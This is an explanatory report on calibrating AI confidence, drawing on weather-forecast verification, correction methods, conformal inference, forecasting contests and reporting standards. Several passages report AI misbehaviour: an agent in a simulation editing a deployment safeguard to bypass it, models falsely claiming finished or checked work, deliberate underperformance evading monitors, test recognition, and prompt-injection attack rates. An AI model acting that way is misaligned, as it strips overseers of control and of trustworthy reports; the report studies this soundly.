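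Histogram binning groups past answers by confidence and, without using a formula, replaces each confidence with the share of its group that was right. A resident of Tampere could similarly have read the forecasters' "74%" as 55%. Isotonic regression also uses observed frequencies, but it never maps a higher confidence to a lower probability. In Tampere it rained on 8 of the 22 days given a 50% chance of rain and on 6 of the 22 days given a 60% chance, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and assign 32% to both.

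More flexible correction rules need more data. In the Laya study, temperature scaling needed about 10 labelled questions per group, while Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80 to reach a similar level of calibration. Isotonic regression can also produce unjustified certainty with small samples. In a group of 25 questions, it gave every answer a confidence of exactly 0% or 100%.

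Applying the same correction to all cases can make calibration worse than applying none. Laya was 22 points overconfident on questions with twelve options and 5 points underconfident on those with three to five. A single temperature could not correct both errors, and it raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. A separate temperature for each group cut the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. This is the same problem of pooled strata as before, but here a developer who ignored it would have made the model's calibration worse.

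### How well the rules carry over

All these figures come from new questions of the same kind as those used for fitting. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* also fitted the corrections on six of its seven sets of questions and tested them on the seventh. In that test, Laya's average ECE fell only to 0.099. Corrections helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions came from the same sets used for fitting, but only 21 when they came from a set left out.

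In the study's test with capital letters, the histogram correction fitted on normal text gave Laya 63% of the benefit of one fitted on capitalized text. For Maya-v1, the fine-tuned version, the figure was only 38%. The 63% applies to one model and one kind of shift, so it shouldn't be used as a rule of thumb. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so an answer counted as right if it agreed with that model's label.

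A change of language is a more realistic shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* describes a correction that needs no answer key. The developer asks the model each question twice and fits a rule that predicts from the model's internal state whether the two answers will agree. The researchers fitted the rule on mathematics questions in some of eight languages and tested it on others, for example fitting on Romance languages and testing on the rest. The average ECE was 0.076, against 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities.

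A simpler version adjusts only the token probabilities. It did almost as well across languages, with an ECE of 0.081, but it did worse than no correction on a different kind of mathematics question (0.140 against 0.101). The method's mathematical guarantee covers only agreement between answers, which can be perfect even when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The guarantee also holds only when the new questions resemble the old ones.

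The broadest test is on images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as X-rays from a different scanner or animals photographed in new places. They compared ten corrections applied after training and five training methods.

For single models, the best approach was to add irrelevant pictures, in this case photographs of textures, to the images used for fitting the correction. The number added was about a tenth of the original set, and they helped even when the task was reading mammograms. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. Textures probably help because the model has no basis for classifying them, so the fitted correction lowers its confidence in general. That helps on shifted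 images, where models tend to be overconfident, but it can leave them underconfident on familiar ones. Better calibration under shift did often come with worse calibration on the original kind of image, which fits this explanation.

The advice changes for ensembles. Averaging three models improved calibration under shift regardless of the correction used, and Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results by applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging. Adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. The best-calibrated systems were ensembles whose members were first trained on very large, general image collections. The study covers only image classification, but its range of real shifts makes it better evidence than the tests with artificial distortions.

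### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can also correct confidence during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that image and language models under ordinary training were best calibrated at an early stage. Further training made calibration worse while adding little accuracy.

*CALIBER* puts calibration into the reward. The model states a confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. For each attempt at a problem, the reward is

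1 if the answer is right + 1 if the format is right + [1 − (*p*₁ − *s*)²] + [1 − (*p*₂ − *c*)²]

The first confidence is *p*₁, and *s* is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that succeed. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the best first confidence is 75%. The second confidence is *p*₂, and *c* is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if not, so the last term is one minus a Brier score. Without the reward for right answers, a model could give a wrong answer on purpose, state 0% confidence, and receive the full calibration reward.

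The researchers trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and then tested the models on other subjects. GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions that OpenAI's models had often got wrong. The table is for the smaller of two models. The skill column compares its Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the model's own accuracy on that test. (*CALIBER* doesn't report skill, but it follows from the published figures.)

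| Test | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, CALIBER | Accuracy, CALIBER | Skill, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.028 | 78% | 24% |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 38% | −4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 63% | 26% |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 5% | about −240% |

The second column shows a copy of the model trained on the same problems without the calibration terms. The figures imply that this copy stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time on mathematics and GPQA. Before this training, its average confidence on GPQA was at most about 78%. Another copy, whose reward added a Brier score for the confidence stated after the answer, had an ECE of 0.149 on GPQA. These results come close to the direct test that Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong grading lacked, and they support the argument. They also go further than its arithmetic, because the right-or-wrong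 reward raised stated confidence rather than just leaving it unchecked.

The improvement carried over to every new subject, but good calibration carried over only in part. On SimpleQA the model was right 5% of the time, while its average stated confidence was as high as about 35%. On GPQA its confidence was fairly well calibrated but carried almost no information about which answers were right. The larger model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025 and a skill of about 16%, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.399. The mathematics results are also slightly flattering because the researchers used the same mathematics questions to choose which stage of training to keep.

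A further experiment shows that a test on familiar questions can miss large calibration errors on other questions. The researchers swapped the two targets, so that the model learned to predict *c* before reasoning and *s* afterwards. For the smaller model, the swap barely changed the ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the swapped version, which was much worse on SimpleQA.

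### Updating as outcomes arrive

The AI corrections described so far stay fixed after release, unlike the sliding window. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a method that keeps adjusting the answer sets of conformal prediction after release.

Suppose the sets should miss the right answer 10% of the time. The method keeps a working miss rate, αₜ, and uses it to decide how large the next set should be. After each outcome it updates the rate:

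αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.10 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A success raises the rate by 0.001, which makes the next set slightly smaller, so it takes nine successes to cancel one miss.

The proof that this works is short. Adding up the updates over *n* cases gives

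average miss rate − 0.10 = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / (γ*n*)

The working rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the next update raises the rate. The next update lowers a rate above 1, because the set is then empty and always misses. The top of the fraction therefore stays at about 1 or less while the bottom keeps growing. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the average miss rate will be within about one percentage point of 10%, however the world changes and however bad the model is.

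The step size γ involves the same trade-off as the length of a window. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the sets less stable. The guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so a system could meet it uselessly by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

Probabilities have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses each day's weather.

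The forecaster needs some randomness. If the opponent could predict each forecast exactly, he could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would be at least 50 points off.

A simple version of the method allows forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each of these, the forecaster keeps a running total of how many more wet days there have been than the forecasts implied. If some forecast has a total of exactly zero, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, because the total for 0% can't fall below zero and the total for 100% can't rise above it, there must be two neighbours, say 30% and 40%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favoring the one with the smaller error. Rain reduces the error at 40% and increases it at 30%, and a dry day does the reverse.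 With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, the observed frequencies stay within about one step of the stated ones, so finer steps make the remaining error smaller.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster can achieve calibration over a long record just by keeping track of past errors, without ever looking at a weather map. Unlike Ann, who always stated the base rate, this forecaster doesn't need the base rate to stay the same. Calibration over a long record is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the weather. To find out whether a forecaster knows anything about particular days, we have to look at resolution, or at skill compared with a good simple reference.

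The trick works only for a forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way. A language model that answers 2,000 new questions without being told which answers were right can't use it. If its confidence is calibrated anyway, the model or whoever corrected it must at least have estimated its accuracy on those questions well.

Sliding windows, adaptive conformal inference and Foster and Vohra's method all depend on fresh outcomes from the cases where people are relying on the forecasts. AI developers often get these outcomes late or not at all. A benchmark can't replace them, because refitting a model's confidence every week on the same exam questions gives the same correction every week, however much the users' questions have changed. To keep the correction up to date, someone has to sample the model's answers to users and check which were right.

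## Where the comparison with weather holds and where it fails

Random samples of users' questions would let AI developers check confidence much as weather services check rain forecasts. Whether they could then trust the result depends on an argument that meteorologists have had little reason to spell out, because its premises are mostly true of weather:

1. Outcomes become known soon, and for nearly all forecasts.
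2. Someone defines the event before making the forecast.
3. The forecast doesn't change the outcome.
4. The system behaves the same way when tested as when used.
5. The system and its surroundings change more slowly than outcomes accumulate.

Therefore a developer who verifies a model's confidence as weather services verify their probabilities can rely on it after release.

If a premise fails, the confidence may still be right, but the developer's record no longer shows that it is.

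### Which answers get checked

A weather service learns within days whether it rained, regardless of what it forecast. An AI company usually doesn't find out whether an answer was right, because a user who asks about, say, a clause in a lease has no reason to report back.

Suppose a model gives many answers with 80% confidence, and 80% of the ones people checked were right. If people checked 99% of all the answers, overall accuracy must be between 79.2% and 80.2%. If they checked 60%, it could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

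Where it lies in that range depends on why people checked. Choosing answers by topic doesn't bias the result if each topic is judged separately, but people often check because an answer turned out badly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and users report 20% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. They report 40 of the 200 wrong answers and 16 of the 800 right ones, so 71% of the reported answers are wrong.

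OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a test of this kind. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for such errors, and warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. CAWCR notes that even skewed samples can give a good idea of which forecasting method is better, and OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, testing on old models' mistakes tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement. OpenAI makes a similar point about a different test, made of attacks designed to get past its earlier models, on which it expected those models to do worse.

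A model's advice can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, so every outcome in the test is known. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. Researchers who followed its advice would skip the hypotheses it gave a 10% chance, and nobody would find out how many of those were true.

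Developers can answer much of this objection by checking a random sample. If they check 400 of the answers the model gave with 80% confidence, they will measure the accuracy of all such answers to within about four percentage points 95% of the time, even if there are millions of them. This works when an expert can establish the right answer at a reasonable price, but not when the truth depends on something the developer can't see, such as whether a user's rash went away.

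### What counts as a correct answer

Weather observations contain errors too. Instruments can be biased, and one gauge may not represent the area around it. According to CAWCR, forecasters usually ignore these errors, which is acceptable when the observation errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

That condition is hard to meet when an AI model's confidence is close to 100%. Suppose a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. Among calibrated answers at 50% confidence, the two kinds of mistake cancel, and the grader marks half of the answers right. At 99% confidence, the grader marks only 94.1% right, so a perfectly calibrated model seems to be wrong about six times as often as its confidence implies.

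Many AI answers also can't be checked against a plain fact. HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, awards points for each criterion an answer meets. OpenAI points out that long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before this adjustment but lost by 57.0 to 56.5 after it. The National Weather Service's threshold of 0.01 inch is also arbitrary, but the HealthBench adjustment depends on someone's opinion of how long an answer should be.

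Whether a task succeeded can be even harder to judge. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main copy, so Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception and tried again. Someone who checks only whether the changes went live might record a success, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the run as serious misbehaviour. Developers also can't simply take the agent's word for it. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, OpenAI found that models sometimes claimed to have finished or checked things they had not.

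A developer can still define the event in advance by stating confidence in how the answer will be graded. "There is an 80% chance that two of these three doctors would accept this answer" is as checkable as a rain forecast. Users then need to know that the number refers to the doctors' verdict, which may differ from what is best for the patient. Some questions will also turn out to be unusable, as five badly worded problems did in the study of open conjectures.

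### When people act on the forecast

A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast of flood deaths could affect how many people die. If people believed the warning and evacuated, fewer would die and the forecast would look exaggerated. Weather services mostly avoid this problem by checking their forecasts against the weather rather than the damage.

AI developers often can't prevent a model's predictions from changing the outcomes. Suppose patients with certain test results have a 60% chance of developing sepsis if untreated and a 30% chance if treated early, and staff treat anyone whose stated risk is 50% or more. If the model outputs 60%, staff treat these patients and 30% develop sepsis. The developer concludes that the model is overconfident and corrects the figure to 30%. Staff then stop treating these patients, and 60% develop sepsis. No single stated risk is calibrated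 for these patients. Although the staff are trying to help, they have the same effect as Foster and Vohra's opponent.

If staff increase care gradually as the stated risk rises, a stated risk can be calibrated. Suppose the actual risk is 60% minus half the stated risk. A stated risk of 40% then comes true 40% of the time. But a nurse who reads it as the risk of doing nothing, which is 60%, will underestimate the danger by 20 points.

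A forecast is easier to check if it states what the probability assumes, such as "60% without treatment", and if staff record who was treated. Comparing the untreated patients with the forecast is still unreliable, because staff chose whom to treat and may have had information that the model lacked. A more reliable test is to hide the forecasts from staff for a trial period and compare them with what happens under ordinary care. Hiding them is easy to justify when the model is unproven, but much harder once there is reason to think its warnings save lives.

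An agent that states its chance of finishing a job is forecasting its own behaviour, so it could make a low forecast come true by not trying. Rewarding calibration alone would encourage this, which is why *CALIBER* also rewards right answers. The worry is plausible because OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This is no evidence that Astra ever fails on purpose to protect a forecast.

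### Models that recognise tests

A physics-based weather model runs the same code whether or not anyone will verify the result. Human forecasters know they are being scored, but their service scores all their forecasts, so they have no unscored ones to treat differently.

Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was going on. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The table gives OpenAI's figures for Astra and earlier models. The first three rows come from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested for deception and sabotage in six invented scenarios.

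| Setting | Model | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real work behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

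*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the next Astra, released in November, showed more signs of awareness than this one.

Rates from different rounds of testing are hard to compare. In an earlier round, according to Forkast, Apollo found awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 scored 27.7% in the later round, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the version, the scenarios or the settings. Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is better evidence because both were tested in the same round.

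Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may stop appearing in a model's written thoughts as training continues. The count can also overstate the problem, because a model may mention a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't say how much this influenced its actions. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days.

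All these tests concern safety. They don't show whether a model states a different confidence when it suspects a test, which is what matters for calibration. If it does, the questions it takes for tests are one more stratum whose share changes on release. Suppose a model is calibrated when it thinks it is being tested and 10 points overconfident otherwise. If it recognises 41% of test questions as tests, the developer will measure average overconfidence of about 6 points. If it takes 1% of users' questions for tests, its average overconfidence with users will be about 10 points.

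OpenAI made this kind of comparison in its coding simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra received about 57% fewer. Its better result therefore doesn't seem to depend on evaluation awareness that it expressed in writing.

Developers can also make tests more like real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own final reply. This is harder when the model uses tools, because the test must also simulate the tools' responses. In the Astra simulation, a judge model compared the real and simulated versions of each task side by side and mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart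 would have done so 50% of the time, so the imitation was good but not perfect.

Checking a random sample of answers the model has already given to users avoids the problem altogether, because those answers were never part of a test, but it can only be done after release.

### Models that change before the record is long enough

Weather services also replace their models, and the climate changes. But they observe new outcomes every day, so they can usually build up a useful verification record between changes.

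OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. It then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7 and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, followed on November 17, 75 days after the first Astra card.

Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen answers from a model each week. After 75 days they will have checked about 2,100, which is plenty for a rough reliability diagram. But if a tenth of the answers carry 99% confidence, they will have checked only about 210 of those, and they need about 1,000 to notice a doubled error rate. A question that takes four months to settle won't have an outcome before the next version arrives.

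Users' questions change as well. OpenAI lists drift in its traffic as one reason its pre-release estimates are imperfect. Some users are attackers, who search for inputs that a model gets wrong and try again when they fail. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates apply to attacks that already existed, and attackers can study how these failed when they design new ones.

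A new version every 75 days is no great obstacle, however, to a developer who learns within minutes whether a program passes its tests and can collect thousands of outcomes in a day. Reforecasts and parallel runs also give a new model a partial record before it goes live. A hospital that needs a long record could insist on keeping one version of a model, as it might keep an older machine whose errors it understands.

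### Forecasts of public events

AI forecasts of public events meet most of these premises. The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests in which AI bots give probabilities for questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers write down in advance what will settle each question and drop questions that turn out to have no proper answer. The outcomes are known within months. A bot's forecast is very unlikely to affect Tesla's deliveries, and a bot that recognises the contest can't look up the result, because there is no result yet.

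From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten experienced human forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared the result with the Pros' combined forecasts.

On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, roughly as if they had given 65% to outcomes that the Pros gave 80%. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, which is like giving 79% where the Pros gave 80%. In the summer they scored −0.26, and Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that such a small gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). This doesn't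 prove that the teams were tied. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better.

The choice of bots matters a great deal. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to people and bots. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on August 20 bots held first, fourth and fifth place and five of the top ten. (De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup.) AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished the summer first and second. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cautions that luck plays a large part in who wins. Similar results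 across several contests are better evidence that the bots are good. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using different questions.

None of these results measures calibration alone, because the scores combine it with resolution. Sixty-three of the 99 shared questions in spring had yes-or-no answers, and dividing those among ten probability bands would leave about six in each.

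The bots are also more than language models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* says that most winners combine several forecasts, correct the result for calibration, and keep it within set limits. Someone who asks the same language model a question in a chat window gets none of this. Even the simpler bots that Metaculus runs itself get a summary of recent news and a prompt to consider the status quo.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such contests use short-term questions, and that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. The company has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by people, but it is right that a contest settled within months can't test forecasts for the next decade.

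We can learn even less from the contests about other uses. In St. Louis, good calibration on one question about rain didn't carry over to a very similar one. A question about Tesla's deliveries and one about a child's dose of medicine are far less alike. The contests also don't meet the last premise, because models change so fast. Metaculus's best in-house bot in spring ran on GPT-5.1, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

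### Sorting AI uses

The table sorts six uses by how many premises they clearly meet. The entries are judgements, and details could change several of them.

| Use | Outcomes known soon | Event defined | Outcome unaffected | Same in test and use | Slow change | Clearly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily forecasts from an AI weather model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Public events in the next few months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
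| Whether code will pass automatic tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | 3 |
| Sepsis warnings in a hospital | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 2 |
| Factual questions to a chatbot | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | 1 |
| Agents working alone on long tasks | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | No | 0 |

"Slow change" is relative to how fast outcomes arrive, so code gets a yes even though coding models are replaced as often as any others. Code also gets a yes for "event defined", but only when the event is passing the tests. Whether the program does what its user wanted is less clearly defined, so using that as the event would lower code's count of yeses.

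The count also doesn't show how hard a gap is to close. A chatbot's developer could turn the first "no" in that row into a "yes" for many factual questions by paying experts to check a random sample every week. For an agent that works alone for days, someone would first have to define success and then find a way to check it without relying on the agent's own report.

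## What a report on AI confidence should contain

Developers who check a random sample of their model's answers still need to publish the results in a format that lets others judge them. Weather services have worked out most of that format. The list below adapts it to AI confidence, as an inference from the weather case.

### Ten items

1. The event and its date. The report should define a correct answer, name who judges it, and say when. The St. Louis forecasters did well on one definition of rain and badly on another that looked nearly the same.
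2. How the tester obtained the confidence, including the model's settings and any correction. Buschow and Bröcker (2023), in *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification*, hold that verification should use only the forecasts actually issued, the outcomes that followed, and the meaning the forecaster gave the numbers. For an AI product, that means testing the percentage that users see.
3. Where the cases came from and how someone chose them, because questions that earlier models failed make a model look overconfident. The report should also say how it counts refusals. Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, explains that meteorologists usually score a forecast of the base rate but leave out places with no forecast. Similarly, a model that gives 25% on a four-option question has made a forecast, and one that declines to answer hasn't.
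4. The number of cases in each stratum, so that readers can see which results rest on very little.
5. A reliability diagram, with a bar chart of how often the model stated each level of confidence. Without the bars, a point based on 10 answers looks as solid as one based on 10,000.
6. The three terms of the Brier score, because skill alone can't distinguish confidence that only needs relabelling, like Cara's forecasts, from confidence that contains no information.
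7. Skill against a named reference, since the choice of reference can turn a positive figure negative.
8. Results on strata that the developer held out, such as the latest months, a subject or a language. Mason warns that tests on past data tend to overstate later performance, and that the danger grows with the number of predictors a modeller has tried.
9. The model version. Even a developer can mix these up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, and the next day the company removed a quote that had really come from Claude Opus 4.6.
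10. A schedule for checks after release, with the result that would make the developer correct the confidence or stop showing it.

### Bins and bands

Error bars are still uncommon in AI testing. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for computing them, says that researchers have mostly treated test scores as exact measurements. It adds that one model's score can change between two runs of the same test by more than the published gap between two models.

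The usual error bar comes from a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using with fewer than a few hundred cases. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, but a model that is right 85% of the time would also get all 20 right in about 4% of such tests.

Another problem with reliability diagrams is that they can change greatly with the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. A developer could try several numbers of bins and choose the most flattering result.

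They propose choosing the bins by isotonic regression, the correction that merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher confidence has the lower observed frequency. This also determines the number of groups. For the European centre's ensemble at Niamey, the method put all forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group, in which it rained 12.5% of the time, and those from 40% to 81% into another, in which it rained 48.1% of the time. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) extends the method to forecasts of quantities, which would suit a model that estimates a delivery time or a price.

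Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. This is sensible for rain forecasts, where an apparent reversal is usually due to chance. But a language model might be less accurate at 99% confidence than at 90%, for example if it confidently repeats a popular falsehood. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and hide this, so the report should show the raw counts beside the reliability diagram.

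A perfectly calibrated model's curve on a reliability diagram will still deviate from the diagonal by chance, and a consistency band shows how far. The band comes from simulations that keep the model's stated probabilities but generate new outcomes as if those probabilities were correct, so each answer given 70% has a 70% chance of being right. Each of a thousand simulations produces a curve, and the band covers the middle 90% of these curves at each probability. If the model's real curve stays inside the band, chance could explain its distance from the diagonal.

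A confidence band, unlike a consistency band, is drawn around the measured curve and shows where the true curve might be. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper on the same diagrams, uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the errors. Users of a small test need confidence bands too. With only 10 answers at 90% confidence, the consistency band runs from 70% to 100%. A model that is right only 75% of the time would land inside it about three times in four, so being inside such a wide band is very weak evidence of calibration.

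Rounding confidence to a few levels makes the errors easier to measure. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the error in the curve shrinks with the square root of the number of cases when the probabilities take only a few values, but with the cube root when they vary continuously. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases with a few levels and eight times as many with continuous probabilities.

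### Cases that resemble one another

Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable, but test questions often aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. The method adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to get such pairs right or wrong together, the error bar grows.

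Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to the company's models. The last column below is a rough conversion from the two error figures.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual error | Clustered error | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 independent questions |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,800 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

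The MGSM result applies to anyone who tests a model in new languages by translating an English test. Ten translations of one problem provide far less information than ten different problems, because a model that can't solve the problem in English probably can't solve it in Thai. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups of related questions next to the total number of questions.

Asking a model the same question several times reduces the variance of its score less than one might expect. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions happened to be chosen. He also warns against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, since this changes the model being tested.

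A few cases can also account for most of a result. In Mason's example, 30 years of rain forecasts for Kalbarri in Western Australia had a correlation of 0.39 with the rain that fell. Without the three wettest years, the correlation was 0.08.

### How weather bodies report

Mason explains that the minimum requirements for becoming one of the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) Global Producing Centres for long-range forecasts include a standard verification system. For probability forecasts, this system includes reliability diagrams and the ROC curves used to calculate AUROC. A hospital group or a government could likewise require a standard calibration report before buying an AI model. WMO also expects its planned comparison of AI and physics-based weather models to support future standards.

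The US Climate Prediction Center gives the public something much simpler. Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, a page last changed in 2003, describes the Heidke score, which counts how often the predicted category was right:

score = 100 × (hits − hits expected by luck) / (forecasts − hits expected by luck)

Random guessing among three equally likely categories is right a third of the time on average. A perfect record therefore scores 100, random guessing scores 0, and a forecaster who is never right scores −50.

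The center publishes one average score for all forecasts and another that leaves out forecasts of equal chances. It also gives the share of the country where it predicted something other than equal chances. Suppose that share is 60% and the center scores 25 there. If each equal-chances forecast counts as a third of a hit, the overall score is 15. Readers need the other two figures to know whether a 15 comes from frequent weak forecasts or rare good ones. An AI developer could likewise report how often a model gives a useful level of confidence and how well it scores in those cases. But the score treats a 40% forecast and a 90% forecast of the same category alike, so it can't show calibration.

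### Five categories, from perfect to dangerously useless

In *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2013) answered a question from a British government report about how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5. They fitted a straight line to each reliability diagram, giving more weight to points with more forecasts, and randomly resampled the data 1,000 times to get a 75% interval for the slope.

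| Category | Interval for the slope | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Includes 1 and stays above 0.5 | Perfect |
| 4 | Stays above 0.5 but excludes 1 | Still very useful |
| 3 | Above 0 but reaches below 0.5 | Marginally useful |
| 2 | Includes 0 | Not useful |
| 1 | The slope is negative | Dangerously useless |

The limit is 0.5 because a forecast has a lower squared error than the base rate only if the observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. On the diagram, the line must therefore rise at least half as steeply as the diagonal.

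Weisheimer and Palmer graded the European centre's reforecasts for 1981–2010 in 21 land regions. Temperature forecasts most often got a 4, and none got a 1. Rain forecasts most often got a 3. Forecasts of dry summers got a 2 in southern Europe and a 1 in northern Europe, where farmers would have done better to ignore them than to act on them.

These labels are useful because a farmer can act on "dangerously useless" without understanding regression. The grades also reward caution. A system that usually states the base rate, and is calibrated when it doesn't, can get a 5 despite low overall skill, because relying on it never leads to a bad decision.

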